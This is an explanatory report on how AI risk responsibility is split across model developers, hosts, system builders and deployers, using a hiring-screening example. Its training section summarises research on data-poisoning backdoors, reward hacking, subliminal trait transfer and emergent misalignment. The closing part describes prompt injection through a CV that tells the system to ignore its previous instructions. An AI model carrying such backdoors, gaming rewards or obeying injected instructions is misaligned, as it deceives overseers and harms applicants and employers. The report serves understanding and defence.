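# Who is responsible for AI risks in the model, the system and the use

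## Models, systems and uses, and who controls each

An AI product usually passes through several organisations before it affects anyone. One company trains a model, other companies turn it into products, and employers, hospitals, banks and public bodies use those products on the people they deal with. Each organisation makes choices that can raise or lower the risk of harm, but few can see the choices the others made. Researchers and regulators discuss this problem under names such as the AI value chain, the AI supply chain and shared responsibility. The task is partly to establish where a risk came from and who could have changed it, and partly to decide who must prevent the harm, explain it or pay for it.

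Many organisations are involved. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) identified a network of about 9,700 organisations. They started from 36 large model companies and drew on more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. Excluding organisations that the documents rarely mention leaves about 4,500. The map is incomplete because private deals do not appear in public documents.

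### The three levels

A *model* is the trained network without anything built around it. A large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, is essentially a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to calculate which text should follow the text it receives. On its own, it has no task, no customers and no access to anybody's files. A *general-purpose model* can do many tasks, and companies build it into many products. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, defines the term in much the same way, requiring that the model be general in what it can do and that others be able to integrate it into a variety of systems.

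A *system* is a working product made up of one or more models plus instructions, data sources, tools, filters and an interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models. Two systems that use the same model can behave quite differently because their builders gave them different instructions and connected them to different data.

A *use* is a system applied to a particular task, by particular people, with particular consequences. Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, gives the example of facial recognition, which may be technically identical whether the aim is to find missing children or to watch a whole population. The use may differ from what the Act calls the "intended purpose", which is the use the seller describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

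Others draw the lines in nearly the same places. In its guidance for cloud customers, Microsoft divides an AI application into platform, application and usage layers. Its platform layer combines the model with the machines that run it, although the two can belong to different companies. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that organisations can evaluate risk at the level of models, systems or use cases, and criticises current practice for focusing on models.

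### The actors, in one example

An employer that receives several hundred applications for each vacancy might buy a screening product from a software firm that has trained no model of its own. The product would instead send text to a general-purpose model that a second company developed and a cloud provider hosts. This arrangement is common. Lever's *Talent Fit AI Brief* states that the company's tool for comparing résumés with job requirements relies on outside language models and on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, and that Lever maintains no models itself. Greenhouse, another recruitment software firm, lists OpenAI as the supplier behind its résumé matching.

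The *model developer* trains the model and decides how to release it. It chooses the training data, the behaviour to reward in later rounds of training and the tests to run before release. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models but do not know how people will use them. The developer in the example can retrain the model but has probably never heard of the employer.

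The *cloud host* runs the model on its own machines and sells access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. It decides which models and versions to offer, what filtering to add and what records to keep. It can also determine what the developer sees. In an archived list of its suppliers, the interviewing company HireVue states that models on Amazon's Bedrock run in environments that Amazon controls, and that the companies that made them have no access to prompts, outputs or logs. This protects applicants' data, but it also prevents developers from seeing how their models handle applicants' résumés. Some products have no separate host. For example, Greenhouse's *Candidate Insights*, which answers recruiters' questions about candidates, sends the question and the relevant candidate data to OpenAI, the model's developer.

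The software firm is the *system builder*. It selects the model, writes the instructions sent with every request, decides which parts of an application the model receives, and designs the screen that shows the result. It knows its own design and test results, but usually little about how the developer trained the model. It can change almost everything around the model, and it can also replace the model. AWS's customer story *Ubidy Reduces CV Review Time by 95% and Improves Accuracy* describes how a recruitment marketplace moved its résumé processing from OpenAI to models on Bedrock.

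The employer is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to work under its own authority. Fabiano takes "authority" to mean the power to decide whether, when and how to use a system. The employer decides which vacancies to screen, what to look for and what a low score leads to. Some products give employers a good deal of control. In Greenhouse, they define and weight the matching criteria. In HiringThing, they can set "knock-out questions" and have the product automatically send rejections based on the answers, according to the company's *How does our applicant tracking system (ATS) use AI?* The employer knows the job and eventually learns how well the people it hired do it. It can change its procedures and any settings the builder provides, or stop using the product.

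The *user* is the recruiter who reads the scores. Recruiters may know the vacancy better than anyone else in the chain but have only a vague idea of what the score measures. They can still open a low-ranked résumé. ADP (2026) describes the ratings from its screening tool as one of many factors for employers to consider, but whether recruiters treat a rating that way depends on how much time they have and what their managers expect.

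The applicant is the *affected person*, who bears the consequences without having chosen the system. Applicants can't change the system's settings, but they control what they write and can complain afterwards if they know there is something to complain about.

### One application through the chain

Suppose a warehouse supervisor applies for a team leader's job after two years away from work caring for a parent. Part of the assessment is complete before she applies, because the product has already sent the job description to the model, which returned a list of skills with a weight for each. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes a real product with this step, in which users may review and modify the skills. In this example, the recruiter looked at the list and did not change it.

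1. The applicant uploads her résumé, and the product strips out the layout and keeps the text.
2. The product joins that text to the weighted skills and to the software firm's standing instructions, which ask for a rating from 0 to 100 with reasons, and sends everything to the cloud host.
3. The host's machines run the model and return a short paragraph and a number, 61.
4. The product displays the number as "moderate match" and places her 112th out of 300.
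5. The recruiter reads the first 40 résumés. The others receive a polite rejection.

Nobody at any of the four companies considered this applicant individually. Her result came from general decisions, and other companies had made most of them before the employer switched the product on:

- The model developer had chosen the training text, and with it the countries, occupations and career patterns that the model would encounter most often. It had also decided what a good answer looks like, which tests to run and which results to publish.
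- The cloud host had decided which version of the model to offer, how long to keep it available, whether to filter requests and what to log.
- The software firm had picked this model over others and worded the instructions. It had settled whether names, addresses and employment dates would reach the model, that the result would be a single number, where "moderate" would begin, and that the list would open with the highest scores first. It had also decided which résumés to test the product on.

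The employer chose to stop at 40 and to reject the rest unread. The skill weights are harder to attribute to one party. The model produced them, the software firm designed the screen that displayed them, and they became the employer's criteria because a recruiter did not change them.

The list also changes after the purchase. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) observe that model companies change models and safety layers after release, while their customers change instructions and data sources. The system someone inspected may therefore differ from the one running a week later.

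### When roles merge, and when they multiply

One organisation can hold several of these roles. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) contrasts ChatGPT, where OpenAI supplies both the model and the system, with Copilot, a system Microsoft built on OpenAI's model. A large technology company that screened its job applicants with its own product, built on its own model and run in its own data centres, would be developer, host, builder and deployer at once. It would face the same decisions as the four companies in the example and could in principle trace them all, but its recruiting staff might know no more about the training data than an outside customer would.

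Organisations also move between roles. Schnurr writes that if the employer used the cloud host's tools to train the model further on its past hiring records, it might become the provider of the altered model under EU law. An employer's share of the work also depends on what it buys. Microsoft says a customer that takes a finished application leaves most of the work to the supplier, while one that rents only computing infrastructure takes on much more. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) concludes that the boundary between provider and deployer is rarely clear in practice.

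Other products use several suppliers or models. Workable, a recruitment software company, lists OpenAI and Microsoft Azure as suppliers that run models for it, and LangChain for coordinating and monitoring those models. ADP's tool combines several models, one of them from OpenAI.

Agents add suppliers that no one chose in advance. An *agent* is a system that receives a goal, works out its own steps and acts through tools such as search engines or other software. A recruitment agent asked for a shortlist might pass the résumés to one model and the interview recordings to another, search the web for each applicant's former employers, and book meetings through a calendar service. The search company has then contributed to a hiring decision, probably without knowing it. Schnurr notes that such connections form only while the agent is running, which makes a written agreement between the companies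 they connect hard to imagine. The connections also lie beyond what Cobbe, Veale and Singh named the accountability horizon, the point past which an organisation cannot see who contributed what. Cen and colleagues prefer the word "network" to "chain", because one company may supply another in one relationship and be its customer in the next.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, had a language model identify the provider and deployer in 9,001 reported AI incidents, and a second model repeat the work on a tenth of them. Under the study's written rules, an employer that runs a system on other people is the deployer. To find the supplier of a faulty component, the models first had to identify the part through which the harm occurred and then its maker, since that part may not be the product in the headline. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance,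 the two models scored between 0.86 and 0.92 for providers and between 0.66 and 0.84 for deployers. Both models came from the same company, so their agreement is better evidence of consistency than of correctness. Still, the scores suggest that it is harder to identify who was using a system than who made it, even with written rules.

### What different authors call the roles

The word "deployer" causes the most confusion. Under the EU AI Act, it means an organisation or person using a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Reed and colleagues use it for the company that adapts a model for a specific purpose, and call the Act's deployer the "user". The definitions in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, cover both. If a software firm adapts a model and an employer uses the resulting system,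 a recommendation that deployers test for bias would apply to the employer under the Act, to the software firm in Reed and colleagues' usage, and to either under the expert study's definitions.

"Provider" is also ambiguous because the Act uses it for providers of both general-purpose models and systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the two have different duties. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, calls those who develop models "producers". The table's entries for that standard mostly follow the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, but "AI subject" comes from a summary by URM Consulting.

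| Role (in the example) | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC 22989 | Reed and colleagues | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | AI producer | Developer | AI developer (general-purpose) |
| Cloud host | No role of its own | AI partner, sometimes also AI provider | No role of its own | AI infrastructure provider |
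| System builder (software firm) | Provider of an AI system; "downstream provider" when it integrates a model | AI provider; also AI customer of its own suppliers | Deployer | AI developer (specialised) or AI deployer |
| Deployer (employer) | Deployer | AI customer | Professional user | AI deployer |
| User (recruiter) | No role of its own | AI customer (end user) | User | AI user |
| Affected person (applicant) | "Affected person", mentioned but not defined in Article 3 | AI subject | Recipient | Affected stakeholder |

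### Responsibility, answerability and liability

The question of who is responsible for an AI risk can mean three things. *Responsibility*, in the narrow sense, is the task of preventing harm by finding the risk beforehand and keeping it under control. *Answerability* is the duty to explain one's actions and the reasons for them to someone entitled to ask. *Liability* is the legal obligation to pay for the harm or otherwise remedy it.

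Many authors write "accountability" for the second of these, or for all three together. Chaturvedi and colleagues follow the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum may question and judge it, and consequences may follow. Publishing information is not enough to meet that standard. If the software firm named its model supplier on a web page but no one could require it to explain a score, it would be transparent about its supplier but not answerable. Security specialists use another convention. In CoSAI's published tables, the "responsible" party does the work and the "accountable" party answers for it. For example, the application developer is responsible for training users, and the organisation using the system is accountable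 for that training.

Suppose the product marks down everyone with a gap in their employment dates, and this is why the warehouse supervisor scored 61. The developer might have prevented this in training, the software firm by removing the dates or rewording its instructions, and the employer by checking some of the rejected résumés. She will ask the employer about her score, since it is the only one of the four companies she knows of. The employer can tell her which skills it asked for and that it read 40 applications, but probably not how the score was produced. Discrimination law determines whether anyone owes her money. The contracts between the companies may then require a different one to pay, but they don't change who could have removed the dates.

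## Risks fixed when the model is trained

The software firm in the hiring example can withhold employment dates from the model, but it cannot easily change what the model learned. The model learned most of this in two stages. In *pretraining*, the developer adjusts the network's numbers, called *parameters*, until the network predicts the next piece of text well across a vast collection of documents, most of them from the web. In *post-training*, the developer trains the model further on selected examples and rewards good answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

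*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) distinguishes first-order risks, which are the ways a system can fail because of choices in its design, from the consequences that follow when the system interacts with the world. A tendency to misjudge foreign qualifications would be a first-order risk, and the unfair rejection of an applicant would be its consequence. An organisation that can rule out a failure need not worry about its consequences, but a customer seldom has the information to rule out a failure that comes from training.

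### Choosing and filtering the data

Nobody can read a whole pretraining dataset, so developers filter it with rules and small classifiers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran web pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset. One filter keeps a page only if a classifier gives it more than a 65% chance of being in English. Others remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or score badly on a measure of quality. Only about 7% of pages with reader comments passed every filter.

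Filters like these determine which languages, trades and writing styles appear often in the training data, so the model handles some better than others. It might interpret an American diploma correctly but misjudge a Polish apprenticeship certificate, and an employer with few Polish applicants would have little reason to notice. The developer can change the data mixture and retrain the model, or the software firm can add the missing information to its instructions once it knows what is missing.

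Filtering also has to guard against *data poisoning*, in which an attacker puts documents into the training data to change how the model behaves. The aim is often a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because their training sets are so big.

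Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of 50 as a noticeable breakdown.

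The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. It did so even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

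It is also unclear how easily an outsider could get text into a real training set. Graf and colleagues estimated from a simulation that planted comments could reach training data in 0.13% of the documents in a large web crawl, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. The bias appeared at every size after pretraining, but post-training removed more of it from the larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, and less than 15% remained in one with 709 million. By contrast, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor planted in 0.1% of the pretraining data survived clean post-training more strongly in larger models, and that capability tests did not reveal it.

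The two studies planted different kinds of behaviour, which may explain why they disagree about the effect of model size. Neither they nor Souly and colleagues poisoned the pretraining of a model close to the size of today's largest, so the figure of 250 is best read as a warning not to rely on scale for protection. A developer that suspects poisoning can search its data and retrain the model, but a customer doesn't have the data or know the trigger, and may use the model for years without seeing anything wrong.

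### The training objective and the habit of guessing

Developers reward a model for something they can measure, such as a correct answer in a test or a program that passes its checks, because they cannot reward good judgement directly. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) mentions two familiar ways this can go wrong. In *reward hacking*, the model exploits loopholes to score well in training. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it learns a goal that works in training but differs from what people wanted. Either problem may stay hidden until a product is used for a task where the behaviour that was rewarded is not what people want. For example, a model trained to produce summaries that graders like might learn to write confident ones, and the recruiter would see only that the summaries read well.

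If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that doesn't know the answer might gain a point by guessing and loses nothing if it is wrong. Training on such tests should therefore encourage guessing, although it is hard to tell from outside how much of a particular model's guessing comes from such training.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Even the best models at the time gave correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence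 Index...*). In October it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*).

These percentages are easy to misread because they leave out the questions a model gets right. Suppose one model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 10 of the other 20. Its rate is 50%. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrong on 12 of the other 60. Its rate is only 20%, even though it gives more wrong answers. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has one of the lowest rates in the Artificial Analysis listing, at 8%.

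The rate depends on the effort setting as well as on training. The 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon was at high effort, which allows more computation for each answer, and Artificial Analysis lists 4% for the same model at medium effort. The rate also varies between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, the setting also used for GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%. A software firm that picks a model for its low rate would have to check the rate again whenever it changes the setting or the version.

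A model that guesses when screening résumés might invent an explanation of an unfamiliar qualification. General scores are a rough guide to how often that would happen. In an earlier round of the same test, Artificial Analysis found that the leading models in six subject areas came from three laboratories. It recommends choosing a model for the specific use when knowledge matters.

### Feedback from people and from other models

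During post-training, people or other models judge a model's answers, and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. If the judges favour answers that agree with them, the model may learn *sycophancy*, which means affirming a user's mistaken beliefs. A recruiter who asks whether a candidate looks unreliable may then be told yes regardless of the evidence. The developer can use different judges or change their instructions. The software firm can keep leading questions out of its own prompts, but it has less control over what recruiters type.

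Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. This is called *distillation* when the new model learns to imitate the existing one. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that distillation can pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to favour owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained more than numbers and punctuation. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on those lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training. The researchers called this *subliminal learning*.

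They repeated the experiment with a *misaligned* teacher, one that behaved in harmful ways its developers had not intended. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but about 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the control models. Training on worked solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect. The researchers filtered out incorrect solutions and any visible sign of misalignment, but about 8% of the student's answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for controls.

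A theorem in the same paper suggests why this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step that reduces its error on some task. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, its parameters cannot move against the direction of the teacher's step. Except in a rare borderline case, the student's error on the teacher's task therefore falls too, even if the inputs it trained on have nothing to do with that task. The theorem covers only a single step, so it does not establish how large the effect becomes in ordinary training. It fits the finding that traits generally passed only between models with the same starting point. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share one, passed traits to each other.

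Researchers disagree about how often subliminal learning would occur in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied open models and concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and learning a small add-on. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions that accompanied the question. One student model, trained with the default instructions of Alibaba's Qwen model, mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when tested with those instructions and in 13% without them, close to the 9% before training.

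*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), by contrast, reports the effect in all eight of its new training tasks, though the effect was erratic. In a summarising task, a preference for whales came through at close to 100% and a preference for giraffes not at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the effect apparently brittle and leaves closed frontier models to future work. Nief and colleagues could not settle the matter for OpenAI's models because the company does not disclose how its retraining service works.

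The risk is probably greatest among one developer's models, where the developer may train a new model on the output of earlier ones. To remove an inherited trait, the developer would have to know which model wrote which data, then replace the data or start from a different model.

### Safety training and narrow training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and to behave acceptably in general. An attacker who can alter the training examples can add an exception. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Whether this worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and little on whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, so an ordinary test of its refusals would not have revealed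 the exception.

Training on a narrow task can also change behaviour far outside that task. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, without comment or explanation. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave illegal advice, praised Nazi ideology and said that AI should enslave humans in reply to ordinary questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before training. For GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

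The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*. Training on secure code did not produce it, and training on the same insecure code did not either when the user in the examples had explicitly asked for flaws, for instance for teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns the intention the examples seem to imply, more than their content.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) are less alarmed in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They point out that the original team picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure because those questions had produced interesting behaviour, and that 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. They repeated the experiment with 240 prompts on GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so in both training runs, each with more than 200 billion parameters.

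They also found that misalignment tended to appear late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs with the problem, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, because the 32-billion-parameter model they followed kept improving at its task after it became misaligned. The two findings are partly compatible, since a company may be able to avoid the misalignment by stopping early but may have to give up some of the skill.

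Later papers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it sensitive to minor features of the training data, and traced an apparently quick cure to differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, and its cause as still contested. Most of the evidence comes from data that researchers made bad on purpose, usually using another model, so it is hard to say how often a company would run into the problem by accident.

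Repairs to a misaligned model may be incomplete. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three remedies lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but particular contexts, including entirely harmless ones, could still bring some out. Cleaner pretraining data might not help much either. The same paper cites a study by Tice and colleagues in which the models from all four choices of pretraining data became misaligned after narrow training, including the one that had behaved best beforehand.

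### Open weights or an interface

The developer's last decision is how to release the model. With *open weights*, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter the model. Otherwise, the parameters stay with the developer or a cloud host, and customers send requests through an interface.

A developer cannot recall an open model. If it discovers a backdoor a year after release, it can publish a corrected version, but the old one will remain in products until each builder replaces it. But builders can examine the parameters and keep a version that works for them. When customers reach the model only through an interface, the developer can correct a fault for all of them at once, but it can introduce one just as quickly. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues warn in *AI Supply Chains* (2025) that an update to a model may break products that depend on it or make them behave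 unexpectedly.

How a model is released also limits which repairs a customer can attempt. With an open model, Schreiber and Goldstein could go back to a copy saved before misalignment appeared. They had no such copies of GPT-4o, which they could retrain only through OpenAI's service, so they made the training steps smaller instead. That removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

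### Whether retraining undoes the developer's choices

When a software firm retrains a model, some of the original developer's choices remain. Hopkins and colleagues examined what remains of them, using more than 10,000 small image classifiers. The classifiers had to tell land birds from water birds in photographs whose background, land or water, often matched the bird. The background stood in for a protected characteristic such as sex. The researchers first trained base models with a penalty for treating the two backgrounds differently, and varied its strength from zero upwards. Then, playing the part of the software firm, they retrained only the last layer of each model on new photographs, with a second fairness penalty.

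Retraining could undo the base model's fairness constraint. But the stronger that constraint had been, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness the downstream firm could reach. The firm's choice of penalty made less difference than the developer's.

The paper also proves a version of this result for a simplified model. Undoing the original constraint requires large weights in the retrained layer, but the firm's own fairness aim limits how large those weights can be, so the firm has to trade one off against the other. Someone who checked only whether the base model's fairness had survived would miss this trade-off and wrongly conclude that nothing had carried over.

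The experiment used bird photographs rather than résumés, and retraining a language model can change much more than its last layer, so the results don't show how strongly a language model's early training would constrain a software firm. They do give reason to doubt both that a product inherits its base model's good properties and that retraining erases the bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes, for example, that safeguards can weaken when a customer retrains a model.

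### What is left to the customer

For many faults, a customer's most effective response is to choose another model. Hopkins and colleagues observe that a firm may have no other way to meet its own design aims. Switching works for faults that vary between models and show up in tests, such as frequent guessing, sycophancy or poor knowledge of a country's qualifications. The software firm in the hiring example could send the same few hundred résumés to several models and count the invented explanations. It could also submit each résumé with and without an employment gap and compare the scores.

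Switching models won't remove a fault that all of them share. Even the lowest guessing rate that Artificial Analysis lists is 4%, and no developer can reward exactly what every customer wants. The software firm can give the model facts about qualifications and let it return "cannot assess" instead of a number. These measures, like withholding dates or checking rejected résumés, reduce the harm without changing the model.

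A customer is unlikely to detect a well-hidden backdoor or a trait inherited through another model's data. The customer can switch models, but would not know whether the switch had removed a fault or introduced one. A second model from the same developer may offer little protection, because the two may share a starting point and some training data. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data came from, as well as how the models behave. A customer depends on the developer's records to trace those origins.

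## Risks added when a model is built into a system

The software firm in the hiring example adds its own parts to the model, usually standing instructions, a memory, a document search, tools that let the model act, and filters on inputs and outputs. Some firms also train the model further. Each addition can reduce a risk that came with the model, but it also brings risks that tests of the model alone may miss.

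### Instructions in layers

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every request, usually without the user seeing them. The software firm can easily change how the model behaves by editing these instructions. For example, the firm could tell the model to quote the line of the résumé that supports each reason it gives, which might make invented explanations easier to spot.

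Several organisations can write such instructions for one product. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that tells a model to be a helpful assistant, a firm that adds an instruction to provide healthy recipes, and a user who asks what to cook. The developer's instructions take priority, followed by the firm's and then the user's.

The researchers tested whether it matters which layer contains a piece of information. They used six models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 50 descriptions of people based on race, religion, politics, health, union membership, sex and sexuality. Information about who the user was came either from the system prompt or from the user. Each model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each kind of user.

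A separate program scored the texts for negative sentiment. For each group described, the researchers subtracted the lowest score for any audience from the highest, then averaged these gaps over all the groups to measure how much the tone varied with the audience. For five of the six models, the average gap was larger when the system prompt stated the user's identity than when the user did. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. It was smaller for each company's smaller model, and practically zero for GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists keep economic inequality in place. When the user identified as a socialist instead, it described centrists as mostly middle-class professionals who value pragmatism.

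In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases in each of 40 scenarios, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant. The researchers changed only the identity of the person asking and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Only B and C swapped places, one of six possible pairs, so tau is 0.67. In five of the six models, rankings differed more from those given with no identity when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

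The two versions differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt also told the model to answer in a way "that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. Some of the effect may come from that extra instruction. A firm that wants to avoid the problem should therefore check whether its prompt asks for tailored answers, as well as where it puts personal details.

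The software firm can check only its own layer of instructions. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, report that most model developers keep their system prompts confidential to protect proprietary information, make attacks harder and preserve safety rules. Some developers publish their prompts but can change them at short notice. Asking the model doesn't solve this, because many models are instructed to refuse and a model's account of its own prompt is unreliable. If a product starts treating one group worse, the firm may be unable to tell whether the cause is its own prompt, one from an earlier layer or the combination.

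How well a model will follow the prompt is also uncertain. *Prompt Governance?* reviews 287 papers and finds support for the claim that explicit values can reduce unsafe answers, but also for the claim that models follow built-in values such as helpfulness more reliably than values a customer defines. The review sorts claims and does not pool measurements, so it cannot show how often instructions fail.

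In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models scored Japanese-style résumés higher when the applicant had a woman's name. Instructing the models to disregard name and gender did not remove the bias in any of them, but taking the name out of the text removed nearly all of it. The software firm can also remove names, although other résumés may reveal an applicant's sex in other ways.

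*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found minimal gender bias in four models given a simple prompt, but substantial bias in favour of women once the prompt included realistic information about the company. Favouritism towards women and Black applicants persisted after the researchers deleted every phrase about diversity from a description of Meta. A software firm that tests only a simple prompt and later adds each employer's company description could easily miss this bias.

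### Memory and document search

A *memory* stores information from earlier conversations and adds it to later ones. It could carry a recruiter's correction about a Polish certificate over to the next application. It can also build a profile of the recruiter that nobody wrote as an instruction. Neumann and colleagues replaced stated identities with hints about what a person likes, does and values. In five of the six models, the hints moved the rankings further from the original order than plain statements did. A firm that searched its stored text for words such as "woman" or "disabled" would miss such hints.

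*Document search*, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), finds passages relevant to a request and adds them to the model's input. It can supply information missing from the training data, such as an official description of the Polish certificate or more recent facts, and it lets the recruiter check the source.

Retrieval can also make a safe model less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Most of the models gave many more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

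Harmful content in the retrieved paragraphs explains little of this. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, and Llama-3-8B answered unsafely 7.9% of the time even with harmless sets. Models sometimes used harmless information for harmful purposes, such as turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. They also sometimes added dangerous knowledge of their own, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that summarising sources is too unlike the situations in safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers rose much less, from 0.3% to 0.7% with harmless documents.

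A follow-up, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), narrows this finding. It tested five open models on hand-picked documents, so that search quality would not affect the results. Each model received either no documents, documents containing the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or unrelated documents. All five models were most harmful when the documents contained the answer. Documents on the same topic without the answer made Qwen-2.5-7B more harmful and Phi-4-14B slightly more harmful, but the other three stayed roughly at or below their usual rate of harmful responses. The models were safest with unrelated documents, which suggests that a longer prompt is not enough to cause the problem.

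Qwen was the third safest of the five models when given no documents and the least safe when given relevant ones. A software firm that compares models before connecting its document search could therefore choose the wrong model.

### Tools, permissions and hidden instructions

*Tools* let a product turn the model's text into actions, such as reading a database, sending an email or booking an interview. *Permissions* determine which data each tool can access and which actions it can take. A tool can make up for a weakness in the model. For instance, an ordinary program could add up an applicant's years of experience, which the model might get wrong.

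Tools also make *prompt injection* more dangerous. In this attack, someone puts instructions into content that the model will read, and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV to make a recruiter's system ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant for interview. The applicant needs no access to the system beyond submitting a CV.

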